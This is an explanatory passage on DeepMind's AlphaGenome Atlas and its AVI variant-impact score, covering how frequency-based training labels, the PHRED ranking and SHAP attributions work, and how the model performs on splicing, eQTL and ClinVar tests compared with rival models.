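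The Atlas stores an average of about 27,000 values for each variant. This is several times the number of human tracks, partly because a variant gets a separate RNA score for each nearby gene in each tissue. About 12,000 of the values are "active allele" scores, which record how strong the signal is rather than how much it changes. The whole Atlas contains about 240 trillion values and takes up one petabyte, or a million gigabytes.

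The Atlas also covers more than 100 million short insertions and deletions (indels), which Google DeepMind took from three large collections of human DNA data, gnomAD, the UK Biobank and the American programme All of Us. A complete list would be impossibly long, because there are about 1.4 million different insertions of one to ten letters and each could occur at any of 3 billion places. The developers scored indels with "shift augmentation", which generally means repeating a prediction with the input moved by a few letters and combining the results.

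The Atlas doesn't include larger rearrangements of the genome or combinations of variants. Avsec has pointed out that it changes the reference genome one mutation at a time, so it can't directly capture the combined effect of several. Two variants in the same enhancer might be harmless alone but harmful together, and adding up their stored scores would not reveal this. Studying such combinations still requires running the model.

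Switzerland Omics points out that geneticists have looked up variants in ready-made tables for years. FAVOR already had more than 160 kinds of annotation for every possible SNV, including conservation and the output of other prediction programs. The Atlas adds a prediction of what each change does in particular tissues. Mafalda Dias and Jonathan Frazer, computational biologists at the Centre for Genomic Regulation in Spain, say that rare-disease researchers usually rely on models that need less computing, because most researchers can't run a model like AlphaGenome across a genome. Dias and Frazer therefore expect the Atlas to be valuable.

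### The comparison with AlphaFold

Google DeepMind modelled the Atlas on its AlphaFold Database of predicted protein structures. The company expanded that database to more than 200 million predictions in 2022, when scientists had determined about 190,000 structures by experiment. Millions of people have used it since. The company says the Atlas is more than 30 times larger, and TechFeed notes that this figure compares the volume of data, not the number of entries. The Atlas has about 45 times as many entries, with 9 billion variants compared with 200 million proteins.

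A database's size is a poor guide to its reliability. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, presented the Atlas as a continuation of the Human Genome Project, telling reporters, "We bought the book, but we did not understand how to read it" (Fortune, 2026). Ben Lehner, a molecular biologist at the Wellcome Sanger Institute in Britain, expects the Atlas to be very useful but said it is no "AlphaFold moment", because models like AlphaGenome do not yet predict well enough for doctors to base decisions on them alone.

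Lehner thinks the remedy is more experimental data, and the difference in how AlphaFold and AlphaGenome were trained supports this. AlphaFold trained on protein structures, which are also what it predicts, while AlphaGenome trained on measurements along the reference genome and has to extrapolate to variants. The AlphaFold Database also gives a confidence estimate for every part of a structure, so biologists can see which parts to ignore. The Atlas has no comparable estimates for the 27,000 values it gives for each variant. Google DeepMind calls the Atlas "a baseline rather than an endpoint" that should improve as the models do.

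### Eighteen numbers about each variant

Users of the online service kept asking for a single score that would tell them whether a variant deserved a closer look, Hariharan said. The developers responded with the AlphaGenome Variant Impact score, or AVI. It comes from a separate, much smaller model, which never sees the DNA sequence. For each variant it receives 18 numbers:

| Inputs | How many | What they describe |
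|---|---|---|
| AlphaGenome features | 10 | Predicted effects on DNase-seq, ATAC-seq, transcription factor binding, histone marks, CAGE, PRO-cap, RNA-seq, polyadenylation, splicing and contact maps |
| AlphaMissense | 1 | Predicted harm from changing one amino acid |
| Protein-disruption flags | 3 | Whether the variant creates a stop codon or shifts the reading of codons, removes the start codon, or removes the stop codon |
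| Conservation scores | 2 | How little the position has changed in evolution, from comparisons of 470 and 241 genomes |
| Indel flags | 2 | Whether the variant is an insertion, and whether it is a deletion |

In polyadenylation, the cell cuts the end of a new RNA copy and adds a tail of A's. A variant that moves the cut can change how long the RNA lasts.

Reducing thousands of predictions to ten features discards information about which tissue each prediction is for. The RNA-seq feature is one number whether the predicted change is in the brain or the colon, so two variants with the same AVI may act in different organs. To find out where a variant acts, a researcher has to go back to the full predictions.

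The list also doesn't include which gene the variant affects. Some genes work well at half their usual output, while others cause disease if one copy fails. A variant that halves a gene's RNA can get the same RNA-seq feature in either case. Only the conservation scores and AlphaMissense give some indirect information about how much the gene matters, and AlphaMissense covers only changes to amino acids.

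AVI includes eight inputs from outside AlphaGenome, so not all of its successes are due to AlphaGenome. Switzerland Omics makes this point about studies that use AVI to find links between variants and traits. For example, a variant can score highly because it introduces a stop codon, which a geneticist could identify using only the codon table.

### From eighteen numbers to one

The simplest way to combine the inputs would be to multiply each by a fixed weight and add up the results. AVI does this, then adds another weighted sum whose weights depend on the variant:

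raw score = (*w* · *x* + *b*) + (*w*ᵥ · *x* + *b*ᵥ) + *o*

Here *x* is the list of 16 inputs other than the indel flags. The weights *w* and the constant *b* are the same for every variant. A small neural network reads all 18 inputs and produces the weights *w*ᵥ and the constant *b*ᵥ for each variant. A network that produces another model's weights is called a hypernetwork. The last term, *o*, adjusts for insertions and deletions.

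This example uses made-up numbers and only two inputs to show why the weights differ between variants. Variants A and B disrupt splicing equally, but only A is at an evolutionarily conserved position.

| | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Splicing input | 2 | 2 |
| Conservation input | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed part (weights 0.5 and 0.4, constant −1) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Weights from the network | 1.2 and 0.1 | 0.3 and 0.1 |
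| Variant-specific part (constant −0.5) | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Raw score | 2.4 | 0.1 |

With fixed weights, A would score 0.4 higher than B. The network raises the weight on splicing for A because the position is conserved, which widens the gap to 2.3. A plain weighted sum cannot let one piece of evidence increase the weight of another. An ordinary neural network could, but it would be harder to see how it reached its score. The developers also prevent the network from producing negative weights, so a positive input never lowers the variant-specific part.

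The network has two layers of 16 or 32 units each, which gives it a couple of thousand parameters at most, compared with AlphaGenome's 450 million. Each training step also switches off a random 40% of the units, a common way to stop a network from memorising its examples. The developers trained many versions with different settings and different samples of the data and kept six. The published raw score is the average of their scores. AlphaGenome needed distillation to avoid running 64 large models, but these six networks are small enough to run every time with little computing power.

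### Rarity as a stand-in for harm

A model of this kind has to learn from variants labelled harmful or harmless. Cheng and colleagues based these labels on how common each variant is, because natural selection tends to keep a variant rare if it makes people less likely to have children. They did not use ClinVar, a public database of variants that laboratories have classified, because its entries are concentrated in well-studied genes and a model trained on it would learn the habits of the people who classified the variants.

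The frequencies come from gnomAD, which pools DNA data from hundreds of thousands of people. For each variant, the developers took a cautious estimate of its frequency in each ancestry group and used the highest. Variants below 0.1% became the "proxy impactful" examples, and those from 0.1% up to 99.9% became "proxy neutral". At 0.1%, about one person in 500 carries the variant. Using the highest frequency makes sense because a variant that is common in any group has evidently been tolerated there. However, a variant common only in a population gnomAD has not sampled will count as impactful. Switzerland Omics calls the cut-off pragmatic but somewhat arbitrary, since frequency is continuous and has no natural break at 0.1%.

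Most rare variants are harmless. They are rare because the mutation happened recently and few people have inherited it. At first sight this ruins the labels, but a noisy label can still produce a good ranking. Take a set of variants with similar inputs, and let *h* be the share that is truly harmful. Suppose every harmful variant is rare, and a fraction *r* of the harmless ones is rare too. Then

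share of rare variants = *h* + (1 − *h*) × *r*

If *r* is 0.5, a set with no harmful variants is 50% rare, and a set with 20% harmful variants is 60% rare. The share of rare variants rises whenever *h* rises. A model that learns to predict rarity therefore ranks the sets by their share of harmful variants, even though it gets many individual labels wrong.

The argument works only if *r* is the same for every set, but differences in mutation rate can make it vary. A C followed by a G mutates to T roughly ten times as often as a typical letter changes. The same harmless mutation at such a site can arise repeatedly in different families, which makes it more likely to pass 0.1%. Without a correction, differences in mutation rate could distort the model's estimates of harm. The developers therefore sorted the SNVs into 96 groups by the type of change (6 types, counting the two DNA strands as one)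 and the letters on either side (4 × 4 combinations). They balanced the rare and common examples within each group. For indels, which were up to 10 letters long, they balanced the examples by length.

This removes the largest distortion, but others probably remain. Mutation rates also depend on letters further away. When selection removes a harmful variant, it also removes harmless ones on the same stretch of chromosome, so harmless variants are rarer near important genes than elsewhere, and some of what AVI learns about a position may reflect the surrounding region instead.

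#### Recessive disease

The assumption that harm keeps a variant rare is weakest for recessive diseases, which appear only in people with two faulty copies of a gene. If a recessive variant has a frequency of 0.1%, about one person in a million has two copies and about 2,000 have one. Selection can act only on the person with two copies, because those with one copy are healthy and pass the variant on.

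Population genetics has standard formulas for the frequency at which new mutations balance the losses from selection. If a single copy does harm, the frequency settles near μ/*s*, where μ is the mutation rate per letter and *s* is the proportion by which the variant reduces a carrier's number of children. For a recessive variant it settles near √(μ/*s*), with *s* now the reduction for people with two copies. In humans μ is about 0.000000012 per generation, which gives:

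| Reduction in number of children | Frequency if one copy does harm | Frequency if recessive |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0000012% | 0.011% |
| 10% | 0.000012% | 0.035% |
| 1% | 0.00012% | 0.11% |

By this calculation, the 0.1% cut-off is better than it looks. Even severe recessive variants fall below it, and a recessive variant would end up among the neutral examples only if people with two copies had at most about 1% fewer children.

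Real frequencies can be far higher, because the formulas leave out chance and any benefit from carrying a single copy. Cystic fibrosis used to kill in childhood, yet its most common mutation, a deletion of three letters, is on more than 1% of chromosomes in people of European ancestry. That is about a hundred times the frequency the formula gives for a lethal recessive variant. The sickle cell variant reaches several percent or more in parts of Africa because one copy protects against malaria. Both variants cause disease, but they count as "neutral" under AVI's rule.

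#### Disease late in life

Natural selection has little effect on diseases that start after people have had their children. The *APOE* ε4 variant greatly raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, yet about one in seven chromosomes in people of European ancestry carry it. Variants like this are a more serious problem for the method than recessive ones. Selection acts slowly against variants that cause recessive disease, but it may barely act against those that cause disease in old age, however severe the disease is.

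A variant with the wrong label can still get an accurate score. AVI's inputs don't include a variant's frequency or position, so a variant that destroys a splice site and causes disease at age 70 will have inputs much like those of the thousands of other splice-site variants that selection did keep rare. It will probably score highly too, which is reasonable because large molecular changes tend to be harmful, whether the harm appears early or late in life.

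The bias should therefore be worst for types of change that matter mainly in later life or mainly in people with two copies of the change. A modest fall in a gene's activity is a plausible example, since most genes tolerate it. AVI would learn to give such changes little weight, even in the few genes where they eventually cause disease. The conservation scores can't correct this, because they also measure the effects of selection, but in other species and over a much longer time. Comparing AVI's accuracy on dominant and recessive diseases, and on diseases of childhood and old age, would help test for this bias.

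CADD takes a similar approach, learning from variants that survived in human ancestors. AVI uses differences among living people, so it can pick up more recent selection. AVI's labels don't come from ClinVar, so researchers can use ClinVar to check its rankings. The two are not wholly independent, though, because laboratories also consider frequency and conservation when they classify variants.

### What an AVI of 20 means

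Raw scores have no natural unit, so the developers convert them to ranks among all the possible SNVs. They use a logarithmic scale called PHRED, which geneticists know from DNA sequencing and from CADD:

AVI = −10 × log₁₀(share of SNVs that rank as high or higher)

| AVI | Share of possible SNVs | Number of SNVs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 10% | 900 million |
| 20 or more | 1% | 90 million |
| 30 or more | 0.1% | 9 million |
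| 40 or more | 0.01% | 900,000 |

Each 10-point increase in AVI makes the group ten times smaller, and a 3-point increase roughly halves it. The highest-ranked variant in the genome would have an AVI of about 99.

An AVI of 20 places a variant in the top 1% of the 9 billion possible SNVs. It doesn't give the probability that the variant is harmful, whereas a PHRED score of 20 in DNA sequencing means a 99% chance that the machine has read a letter correctly. Most of the 90 million variants in the top 1% could be harmless. For example, if 900,000 SNVs caused severe disease and AVI scored every one of them at 20 or above, they would make up only 1% of that group.

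The scale also doesn't show how many variants in a patient's genome will pass a threshold. A person differs from the reference genome at four to five million positions, and 40,000 to 50,000 of those variants would score 20 or more if they were a random sample of all possible variants. The real number should be lower, because most of them are common variants that have survived selection. A laboratory would have to count the high-scoring variants in real genomes to get the actual number.

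Coding and non-coding variants share one ranking. Coding DNA makes up about 2% of the genome and has about 180 million possible SNVs, twice as many as the top 1% of the ranking contains. Coding variants could therefore take up much of the top ranks, so a researcher interested only in enhancers may do better to rank non-coding variants separately.

The raw score and the rank are easy to confuse. *Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS* (2026), which presents an AI system for interpreting variants, reports an AVI of 0.570 for rs6983267, a common variant linked to colorectal cancer, and describes this as high predicted impact. On the PHRED scale, 0.570 would mean that about 88% of possible SNVs rank as high or higher, so the figure is presumably the raw score. In that case, it corresponds to a 64% chance of belonging to the rare group in AVI's balanced training data, and it would have to be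 converted to give the variant's rank among all variants.

The ARGUS system is designed to find which transcription factors a variant affects. Its developers left AVI out of its decisions because a variant's score is the same for every factor. The full predictions differ between factors. For rs6983267, the largest predicted change was 0.206 for the factor SP1 and 0.107 for the protein RAD21.

### Which inputs drive a score

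Each AVI score comes with 18 feature attributions, which divide the score among the inputs. The developers calculated them as SHAP values, which are based on a method from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in 1953 to share a payout among players who had earned it together. Each player gets the average of what they add across every order in which the players could join.

Suppose a typical variant has 0 for both splicing and conservation, so its raw score is −1.5, the sum of the two constants. The network sets new weights for each combination of inputs. With only its splicing input, the made-up variant A from above is the same as variant B and scores 0.1. With only its conservation input, A scores −1.0, if the network again gives conservation a weight of 0.1. With both inputs, it scores 2.4.

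| Order | Added by splicing | Added by conservation |
|---|---|---|
| Splicing first | 0.1 − (−1.5) = 1.6 | 2.4 − 0.1 = 2.3 |
| Conservation first | 2.4 − (−1.0) = 3.4 | −1.0 − (−1.5) = 0.5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.4 |

The two averages add up to 3.9, the difference between −1.5 and 2.4. Google DeepMind calls the attributions "additive" because they and the starting value always sum to the raw score. Each input gets half of the bonus that arises because the two occur together.

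A large splicing attribution for a patient's variant suggests testing the RNA for missing or extra pieces, while a large accessibility attribution suggests a different experiment. In an unsolved case of severe epilepsy, the predictions behind a high AVI pointed to a false splice site in the gene *DNM1*.

Researchers also average SHAP values over many variants to find out what a model relies on in general. *A machine learning framework for predictive interpretation of variants of uncertain significance* does this over 1,000 test variants for a classifier of variants in hereditary cancer. The strongest input was an existing genome-wide harmfulness score, with an average contribution of 0.214, and the fourth strongest was the variant's frequency in the population, with 0.055. AVI could not use frequency as an input because frequency determines its training labels, so the model could predict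 the labels from frequency alone. Leaving frequency out also lets AVI score the billions of variants that nobody has observed.

Attributions can be misleading when inputs overlap. DNase-seq and ATAC-seq both measure chromatin accessibility, so the attribution for a single effect will often be split between them, and each may look less important than splicing, which has only one input. Adding related attributions together before comparing them avoids this. A high conservation attribution is less informative than the others because it indicates that evolution has preserved the position, but not what the position does.

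### A dictionary of motifs

Avsec and colleagues calculated how much each of 20 DNA letters around the *APOL4* variant contributed to a prediction. The Atlas already stores values for all three possible letter changes at every position, so its developers could use them to do the same calculation for every letter in the genome.

Similar runs of strongly contributing letters appear at many places. A common way to find motifs is to cut out these runs, line them up and group the ones that match. The developers identified more than 2,500 motifs *de novo*, meaning from the contribution scores and not from a list of known binding sites, and mapped where each occurs. The collection can therefore include motifs that nobody has yet matched to a transcription factor.

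The developers also used the motifs' contributions to different tracks to infer whether they activate genes, repress them, or change DNA accessibility in different cell types. If changing a motif lowers both accessibility and RNA in liver cells, the motif probably activates genes there, but if only accessibility falls, the motif may only open the DNA. Julia Zeitlinger and Melanie Weilert of the Stowers Institute for Medical Research used the motif collection to sort transcription factors by these roles. The Atlas links the motifs to its variant scores, so users can see whether a variant falls in a motif.

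Changing one letter at a time can miss a motif that has a backup. If an enhancer contains two copies of a binding site and either is enough, damaging one has little effect, so both will seem unimportant. The map also covers only motifs in the reference genome. The leukaemia insertions near *TAL1* create a MYB site where the reference has none, so the map can't show it. A researcher would have to find such a variant through its predicted effect on the gene.

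## Tests on variants whose effects are already known

Researchers can check a model's predictions using variants whose effects are already known. Avsec and colleagues assembled 26 such tests for AlphaGenome, covering gene activity, splicing, polyadenylation, links between enhancers and genes, chromatin accessibility and transcription factor binding. In each test, they compared AlphaGenome with the strongest model from outside the project. AlphaGenome matched or beat that model in 25 of the 26 tests.

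The count includes ties, and the tests overlap. Seven concern splicing, and several others use the same eQTLs for different tasks, so a model that does well on one will tend to do well on the rest. The developers also chose the tests, although some of the data came from the makers of rival models, including ChromBPNet. The margins, which range from large to tiny, are more informative than the count.

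### Unseen stretches of the genome

A separate set of 24 tests measured how well AlphaGenome predicts genome tracks in DNA that the developers had kept out of training. They used the four models trained for this purpose, which beat the best outside model in 22 of the tests. These are some of the gains:

| Prediction | Rival | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in gene activity between cell types | Borzoi | 14.7% |
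| Contact maps | Orca | 6.3% |
| Differences in contact maps between cell types | Orca | 42.3% |
| Amount of transcription starting at a site | ProCapNet | 15% |
| Shape of the ATAC-seq signal | ChromBPNet | 1.6% |
| Shape of the DNase-seq signal | ChromBPNet | 9.5% |

A relative gain depends heavily on the starting score. Raising a correlation from 0.10 to 0.14 is a 40% gain, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.94 is a gain of about 4%. The 42.3% gain in the table may therefore be partly due to a low score for Orca on a hard task.

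These tests stay within the reference genome, so they do not check predictions for altered sequences.

### Whether a variant raises or lowers a gene's activity

For gene activity, Avsec and colleagues used fine-mapped eQTLs from GTEx and compared AlphaGenome mainly with Borzoi:

| Task | Measure | AlphaGenome | Borzoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of an eQTL, including its sign | Spearman's *ρ* | 0.49 | 0.39 |
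| Same, only for variants with very high scores | Spearman's *ρ* | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Direction of the effect | auROC | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| eQTLs recovered when 90% of directions are right | Share of all eQTLs | 41% | 19% |

Avsec and colleagues report a 25.5% improvement in predicting direction, although the score rose by only about 7%, from 0.75 for Borzoi to 0.80 for AlphaGenome. Their figure is higher because, for tasks with two possible answers, they first subtract the score that random guessing would get, here 0.5. That leaves 0.25 for Borzoi and 0.30 for AlphaGenome, a gain of 20%. Rounding and the way they averaged over tissues may account for the remaining difference.

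The last row of the table is probably the most useful to a researcher. Both models are more reliable when they predict a large effect, so a researcher can keep only the predictions above a threshold. With thresholds set so that 90% of the predicted directions are correct, a researcher could keep 190 of every 1,000 eQTLs with Borzoi and 410 with AlphaGenome. About 41 of those 410 would still have the wrong direction, and the other 590 would have no AlphaGenome prediction that meets this standard.

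AlphaGenome also beat Borzoi on insertions and deletions that act as eQTLs. Its lead held in most of the 49 tissues.

### Why direction is easier to predict than size

Across 17,675 fine-mapped eQTLs, the correlation between AlphaGenome's scores and the estimated effects was 0.50. It fell to 0.10 when Avsec and colleagues ignored the signs and compared only the sizes.

A made-up example with six variants shows how this can happen. The model gets every direction right but is nearly useless at predicting size:

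| Variant | True effect | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | −6 | −3 |
| B | −4 | −5 |
| C | −2 | −6 |
| D | +1 | +2 |
| E | +3 | +1 |
| F | +5 | +4 |

Spearman's *ρ* is 0.71 with the signs included, because all three decreases rank below all three increases in both columns. It drops to 0.09 when the variants are ranked only by the size of their effects. Variant C, for instance, has the second-smallest true effect and the largest predicted one.

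The same reasoning gives a formula for a large set of variants. Suppose half of them raise a gene's activity, the model gets the direction right for a share *a* of them, and its predicted sizes are completely random. Then

*ρ* = 0.75 × (2*a* − 1)

*ρ* rises from 0 when the model guesses directions (*a* = 0.5) to 0.75 when it gets them all right (*a* = 1). Under these assumptions, the auROC for direction equals *a*, so AlphaGenome's auROC of 0.80 would produce a correlation of 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 from directions alone. The measured correlation is 0.49 or 0.50, so most of it could come from predicting directions correctly and only a little from predicting sizes. The 0.73 for high-scoring variants is no better evidence about size if it was calculated from signed effects, because perfect directions alone would give 0.75.

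Some of the weakness comes from the data. GTEx reports an eQTL's effect relative to how much the gene's activity normally varies among donors, so a 20% fall counts as larger in a gene whose activity varies little. AlphaGenome's score is a log ratio that isn't adjusted for this variation. GTEx's estimates are also noisy, and fine-mapping favours variants with strong effects, which narrows the range of sizes the model has to rank. Even a perfect model would score below 1 on size, though probably well above 0.10.

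Pearson's *r*, which gives more weight to extreme values, drops less sharply, from 0.39 with signs to 0.20 without them. This suggests that the model identifies some of the largest effects. Still, the predicted fall for the *APOL4* variant in the colon deserves more confidence than its predicted size of two-thirds.

### Finding the variant responsible

All of those tests use variants that fine-mapping had already singled out. A geneticist with forty-one neighbouring candidates first has to find the cause, and AlphaGenome is less impressive at that. Avsec and colleagues tested how well it separates probable causes from other variants at a similar distance from the gene, so that it could not succeed just by favouring nearby ones. Its auROC was 0.68, about the same as Borzoi's. This means that when a probable cause is paired with one of the other variants, AlphaGenome gives the other variant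 the higher score about one time in three.

The researchers then trained a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, on AlphaGenome's scores for different types of measurement. This raised the auROC to 0.75, compared with 0.71 for Borzoi's best result. Scores from all the measurement types worked better than RNA scores alone, which makes sense because a variant that changes both accessibility and RNA is a more convincing candidate than one that changes only RNA. The improvement came from extra training on labelled eQTLs, so a user who only reads AlphaGenome's RNA score will not get it.

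Another test used 338 candidate variants that may cause single-gene diseases and 1,140 that may affect complex traits such as height, each with nine matched controls. Candidates were much more likely than controls to have extreme AlphaGenome scores, but few of them did, especially among those for complex traits. The scores can therefore help researchers choose variants to study, but they are a poor basis for ruling variants out.

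The model did better at linking enhancers to genes. The test used data from CRISPR interference experiments, in which researchers silence an enhancer in living cells and record which genes become less active. AlphaGenome beat Borzoi, particularly for enhancers more than 10,000 letters from the start of the gene. It also came within 1% of ENCODE-rE2G, a model trained specifically for this task on data from the same cell line. When Avsec and colleagues added AlphaGenome's predictions to ENCODE-rE2G, the combination beat both models at every distance.

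### Small margins in splicing

In splicing, AlphaGenome competes with specialised models that were already good, and its lead is narrow. The researchers tested whether its splicing score could separate harmful from benign variants in ClinVar:

| ClinVar variants | AlphaGenome (auPRC) | Best rival (auPRC) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 6 letters into an intron, or synonymous and more than 3 letters from a splice site | 0.66 | 0.64 (Pangolin) |
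| Close to a splice site | 0.57 | 0.55 (Pangolin) |
| Changing an amino acid, but probably harmless to the protein | 0.18 | 0.16 (Pangolin and DeltaSplice) |

A synonymous variant changes a codon without changing the amino acid. For the last row, Avsec and colleagues kept only variants that AlphaMissense rates as likely benign, so that any harm would probably come from splicing. Few such variants are likely to be harmful, which would help explain why the auPRC is low for every model.

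AlphaGenome also ranked first at identifying fine-mapped variants that affect splicing in GTEx, and at predicting which rare variants cause unusual splicing in individual donors. In most of these tests, its splice junction score alone beat earlier models. Predicting which sites the cell joins therefore seems to improve on predicting only the sites.

AlphaGenome lost only one of the splicing tests, on a data set called MFASS. For this data set, researchers put thousands of exons, each with a little of the surrounding DNA, into an artificial gene and measured whether rare variants stopped cells from including the exon. Pangolin scored 0.54, AlphaGenome 0.51, and SpliceAI and DeltaSplice 0.49. AlphaGenome can read a million letters of DNA, but that helps little when the experiment uses only a short piece, which may partly explain the result. Pangolin's lead of 0.03 is larger than any of AlphaGenome's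 three winning margins on ClinVar, so whether AlphaGenome is the best splicing model depends on the test.

The results for polyadenylation are also mixed. AlphaGenome predicts where cells cut the end of an RNA copy clearly better than Borzoi, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.79. But the two models are nearly equal at recognising variants that alter the cut, with auPRCs of 0.629 and 0.621. The gap widens to 0.762 against 0.727 for variants within 50 letters of the cut. The developers never trained AlphaGenome on polyadenylation data, so it must have learned the relevant motif from RNA measurements.

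### Accessibility and short pieces of DNA

AlphaGenome predicts the size of a variant's effect fairly well only for chromatin accessibility. For variants that affect accessibility in people of African ancestry, its scores have a correlation of 0.74 with the measured effects, or 0.45 when only the sizes are compared and not the directions. Accessibility is easier to predict than RNA levels because it depends largely on the DNA sequence around the variant, while a gene's RNA level depends on its promoter, several enhancers and the RNA's stability. AlphaGenome beat both Borzoi and ChromBPNet on this test, and also on data from other ancestries and from microglia, the immune cells of the brain.

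Results for SPI1, a transcription factor in blood cells, look more like those for eQTLs. The correlation between predicted and measured effects is 0.55 when the direction of the effect is included and 0.12 when only its size is compared. Most of the variants with large predicted effects that Avsec and colleagues examined created or damaged an SPI1 motif or a similar one. The predictions therefore often had a sound biological basis, even where the model could not predict how much binding would change.

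CAGI5, a prediction contest, used reporter assays in which researchers had changed the letters of disease-related promoters and enhancers one by one. These assays measure the effect of every variant, so linkage disequilibrium does not affect the results. Using only its accessibility predictions for the matching cell type, AlphaGenome achieved an average correlation of 0.57 with the measured effects, about the same as ChromBPNet and a group of Borzoi models.

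The researchers raised this from 0.57 to 0.63 by applying LASSO to accessibility predictions from all cell types. LASSO is a statistical method that chooses a weight for each track and sets many of the weights to zero. Adding RNA and histone predictions brought the result to 0.65, the best on the contest data. LASSO learns its weights from measured variants, so only the 0.57 shows how well AlphaGenome performs without such data.

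### The *TAL1* mutations as a check on mechanism

Laboratory studies had already worked out how certain mutations near *TAL1* cause leukaemia, so these mutations allow a stricter check than a correlation, which a model can get right for the wrong reasons. The mutations all raise the activity of *TAL1* and fall into three groups: small insertions in front of the gene, a single-letter change inside one of its introns, and mutations beyond its far end.

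Avsec and colleagues looked most closely at an insertion 7,500 letters from the gene that replaces a C with ACG. AlphaGenome predicted the following changes in blood-forming cells:

| Where | Predicted change | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| At the insertion | More of the histone marks H3K27ac and H3K4me1 | An active enhancer |
| Near the start of *TAL1* | Less H3K9me3 and H3K27me3 | Less repression |
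| Along *TAL1* | More H3K36me3 | The cell is copying the gene |
| In the exons of *TAL1* | More RNA | Higher gene activity |

Experiments had shown that a new enhancer forms at the insertion, so the first row agrees with an independent observation. The second and third rows are weaker evidence, because their agreement with the predicted rise in RNA shows only that the model's predictions are consistent with one another.

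The researchers then used in silico mutagenesis to see which letters were responsible. In the normal sequence, no change within 40 letters of the site had any predicted effect on *TAL1*. The insertion created a MYB motif, and damaging that motif removed much of the predicted activity. The laboratory studies had found the same mechanism in 2014. Changes to a second motif nearby, which resembles the binding site of the ETS family of transcription factors, also affected AlphaGenome's predictions. Biologists don't yet know whether this second motif has any function.

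To check whether the model would predict a rise in *TAL1* for any insertion at this spot, Avsec and colleagues compared the cancer insertions with random ones of the same length. They also compared the single-letter mutation with the other possible changes at its position. The cancer mutations had larger predicted effects on *TAL1* than the controls. The difference was greatest in the thymus and in blood-forming cells, the tissues that matter in this leukaemia.

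The controls make this good evidence that AlphaGenome can reconstruct a mechanism from sequence alone. However, the test covers only one gene, which the developers chose already knowing the mechanism, and the new enhancer is close to that gene.

### Distant enhancers and differences between tissues

The test results show AlphaGenome's difficulty with enhancers more than 100,000 letters from their gene. In every eQTL test that Avsec and colleagues ran, accuracy falls as the distance between variant and gene grows, and AlphaGenome improves only slightly on Borzoi beyond 35,000 letters. Variants in the *SHH* limb enhancer, almost a million letters from the gene, therefore fit within AlphaGenome's input but are well outside the range where its predictions are reliable. AlphaGenome still usually predicts the direction of the effect correctly for its highest-scoring variants at any distance, so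 the main risk is that it misses effects.

Differences between tissues are also hard to predict. A high correlation across genes can hide this, because some genes are highly active almost everywhere and others are nearly silent, so a model that predicted each gene's average for every tissue would still score well. When the researchers adjusted the data to leave only the differences between cell types, AlphaGenome's accuracy dropped, although it still beat Borzoi. Similarly, the model locates splice sites accurately but is less precise about exons that cells include only part of the time or only in some tissues.

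The problem is worse for closely related cells, such as an immune cell before and after activation. Gayoso and colleagues write that sequence models "poorly distinguish related cell states". They report that AlphaGenome 2 finds twice as many causal eQTLs from single-cell data at 90% precision.

When the Atlas came out, Avsec said that AlphaGenome works well for variants in promoters and splice sites but can miss others, particularly in enhancers, and that it is less accurate overall than AlphaFold (Kahn, 2026, *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions for the effect of all 9 billion*). The model also has a limited ability to predict indirect effects, according to the Atlas preprint. For example, a variant that reduces the amount of a transcription factor may change the activity of hundreds of genes on other chromosomes. AlphaGenome cannot include these changes because it predicts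 effects only within the million letters around the variant.

### AVI on ClinVar

AVI faces a different test from AlphaGenome, because a user wants it to rank variants by likely harm and not by molecular effect. Google DeepMind calls its performance "best-in-class" on many tests of harmful variants. Agentpedia (2026), in *AlphaGenome Atlas: Complete Guide*, lists the preprint's auPRCs for separating harmful from benign single-letter variants in ClinVar, and these support the claim for four of five classes:

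| Class of variant | AVI | Best rival | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intronic | 0.76 | GPN-Star-V | 0.44 |
| Synonymous | 0.57 | CADD 1.7 | 0.35 |
| 3′ UTR | 0.50 | GPN-Star-M | 0.18 |
| Protein-altering | 0.90 | GPN-Star-V | 0.86 |
| 5′ UTR | 0.26 | GPN-Star-V | 0.27 |

Untranslated regions (UTRs) are the parts of the RNA before (5′) and after (3′) the code for the protein. GPN-Star is a family of models that learn from the genomes of many species which DNA changes persist through evolution.

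AVI's largest leads are for variants that leave the protein code intact, where conservation alone is a weak predictor. In introns, AVI benefits from AlphaGenome's splicing predictions, which GPN-Star does not have. A specialised splicing model would probably come closer to AVI than GPN-Star did, since Pangolin was only 0.02 behind AlphaGenome on a similar set of ClinVar variants. AVI's lead is small for protein-altering variants, where much of its performance presumably comes from AlphaMissense.

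AVI's inputs may explain the 5′ UTR result. A variant in this region can create a false start codon, which makes the ribosome start in the wrong place and produce less of the protein, even though the amount of RNA may hardly change. None of AlphaGenome's tracks measure translation, and AVI's start-codon input covers only the loss of the normal start codon.

None of the five classes covers DNA between genes, where many enhancers lie, so the ClinVar scores don't measure performance on the type of variant that Avsec considers hardest.

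#### Why the classes need separate scores

Calculating one score across all the classes would make almost any program look better. Suppose a test set has 1,000 protein-altering variants, half of them harmful, and 1,000 intronic ones, of which 20 are harmful. A program gives every protein-altering variant a score of 1 and every intronic variant a score of 0. Harmful and benign variants within a class get the same score, so the program's auROC is 0.5 in each class, but it is 0.81 for the combined set.

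Lu, Lin and Brandes (2026), in *Genomic heterogeneity inflates the performance of variant pathogenicity predictions*, found this effect when they evaluated recent large models. Harmful variants are more common in some parts of the genome than in others, and this had inflated the models' reported accuracy. Scoring each class of variant separately reduces the problem but may not remove it. For example, intronic variants right next to a splice site are often harmful, while those deep inside an intron seldom are, so a model can score well on intronic variants as a whole partly by detecting where the splice sites are.

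#### Shared evidence

Laboratories classify variants for ClinVar partly from frequency, conservation and the output of prediction programs. Switzerland Omics objects that the programs being tested use much of the same evidence. For example, a laboratory might call a variant harmful partly because its position has hardly changed in evolution. AVI, which has two conservation inputs, might rank the variant highly partly for the same reason. This would count as a success in the test even if the variant were harmless and both the laboratory and AVI were wrong.

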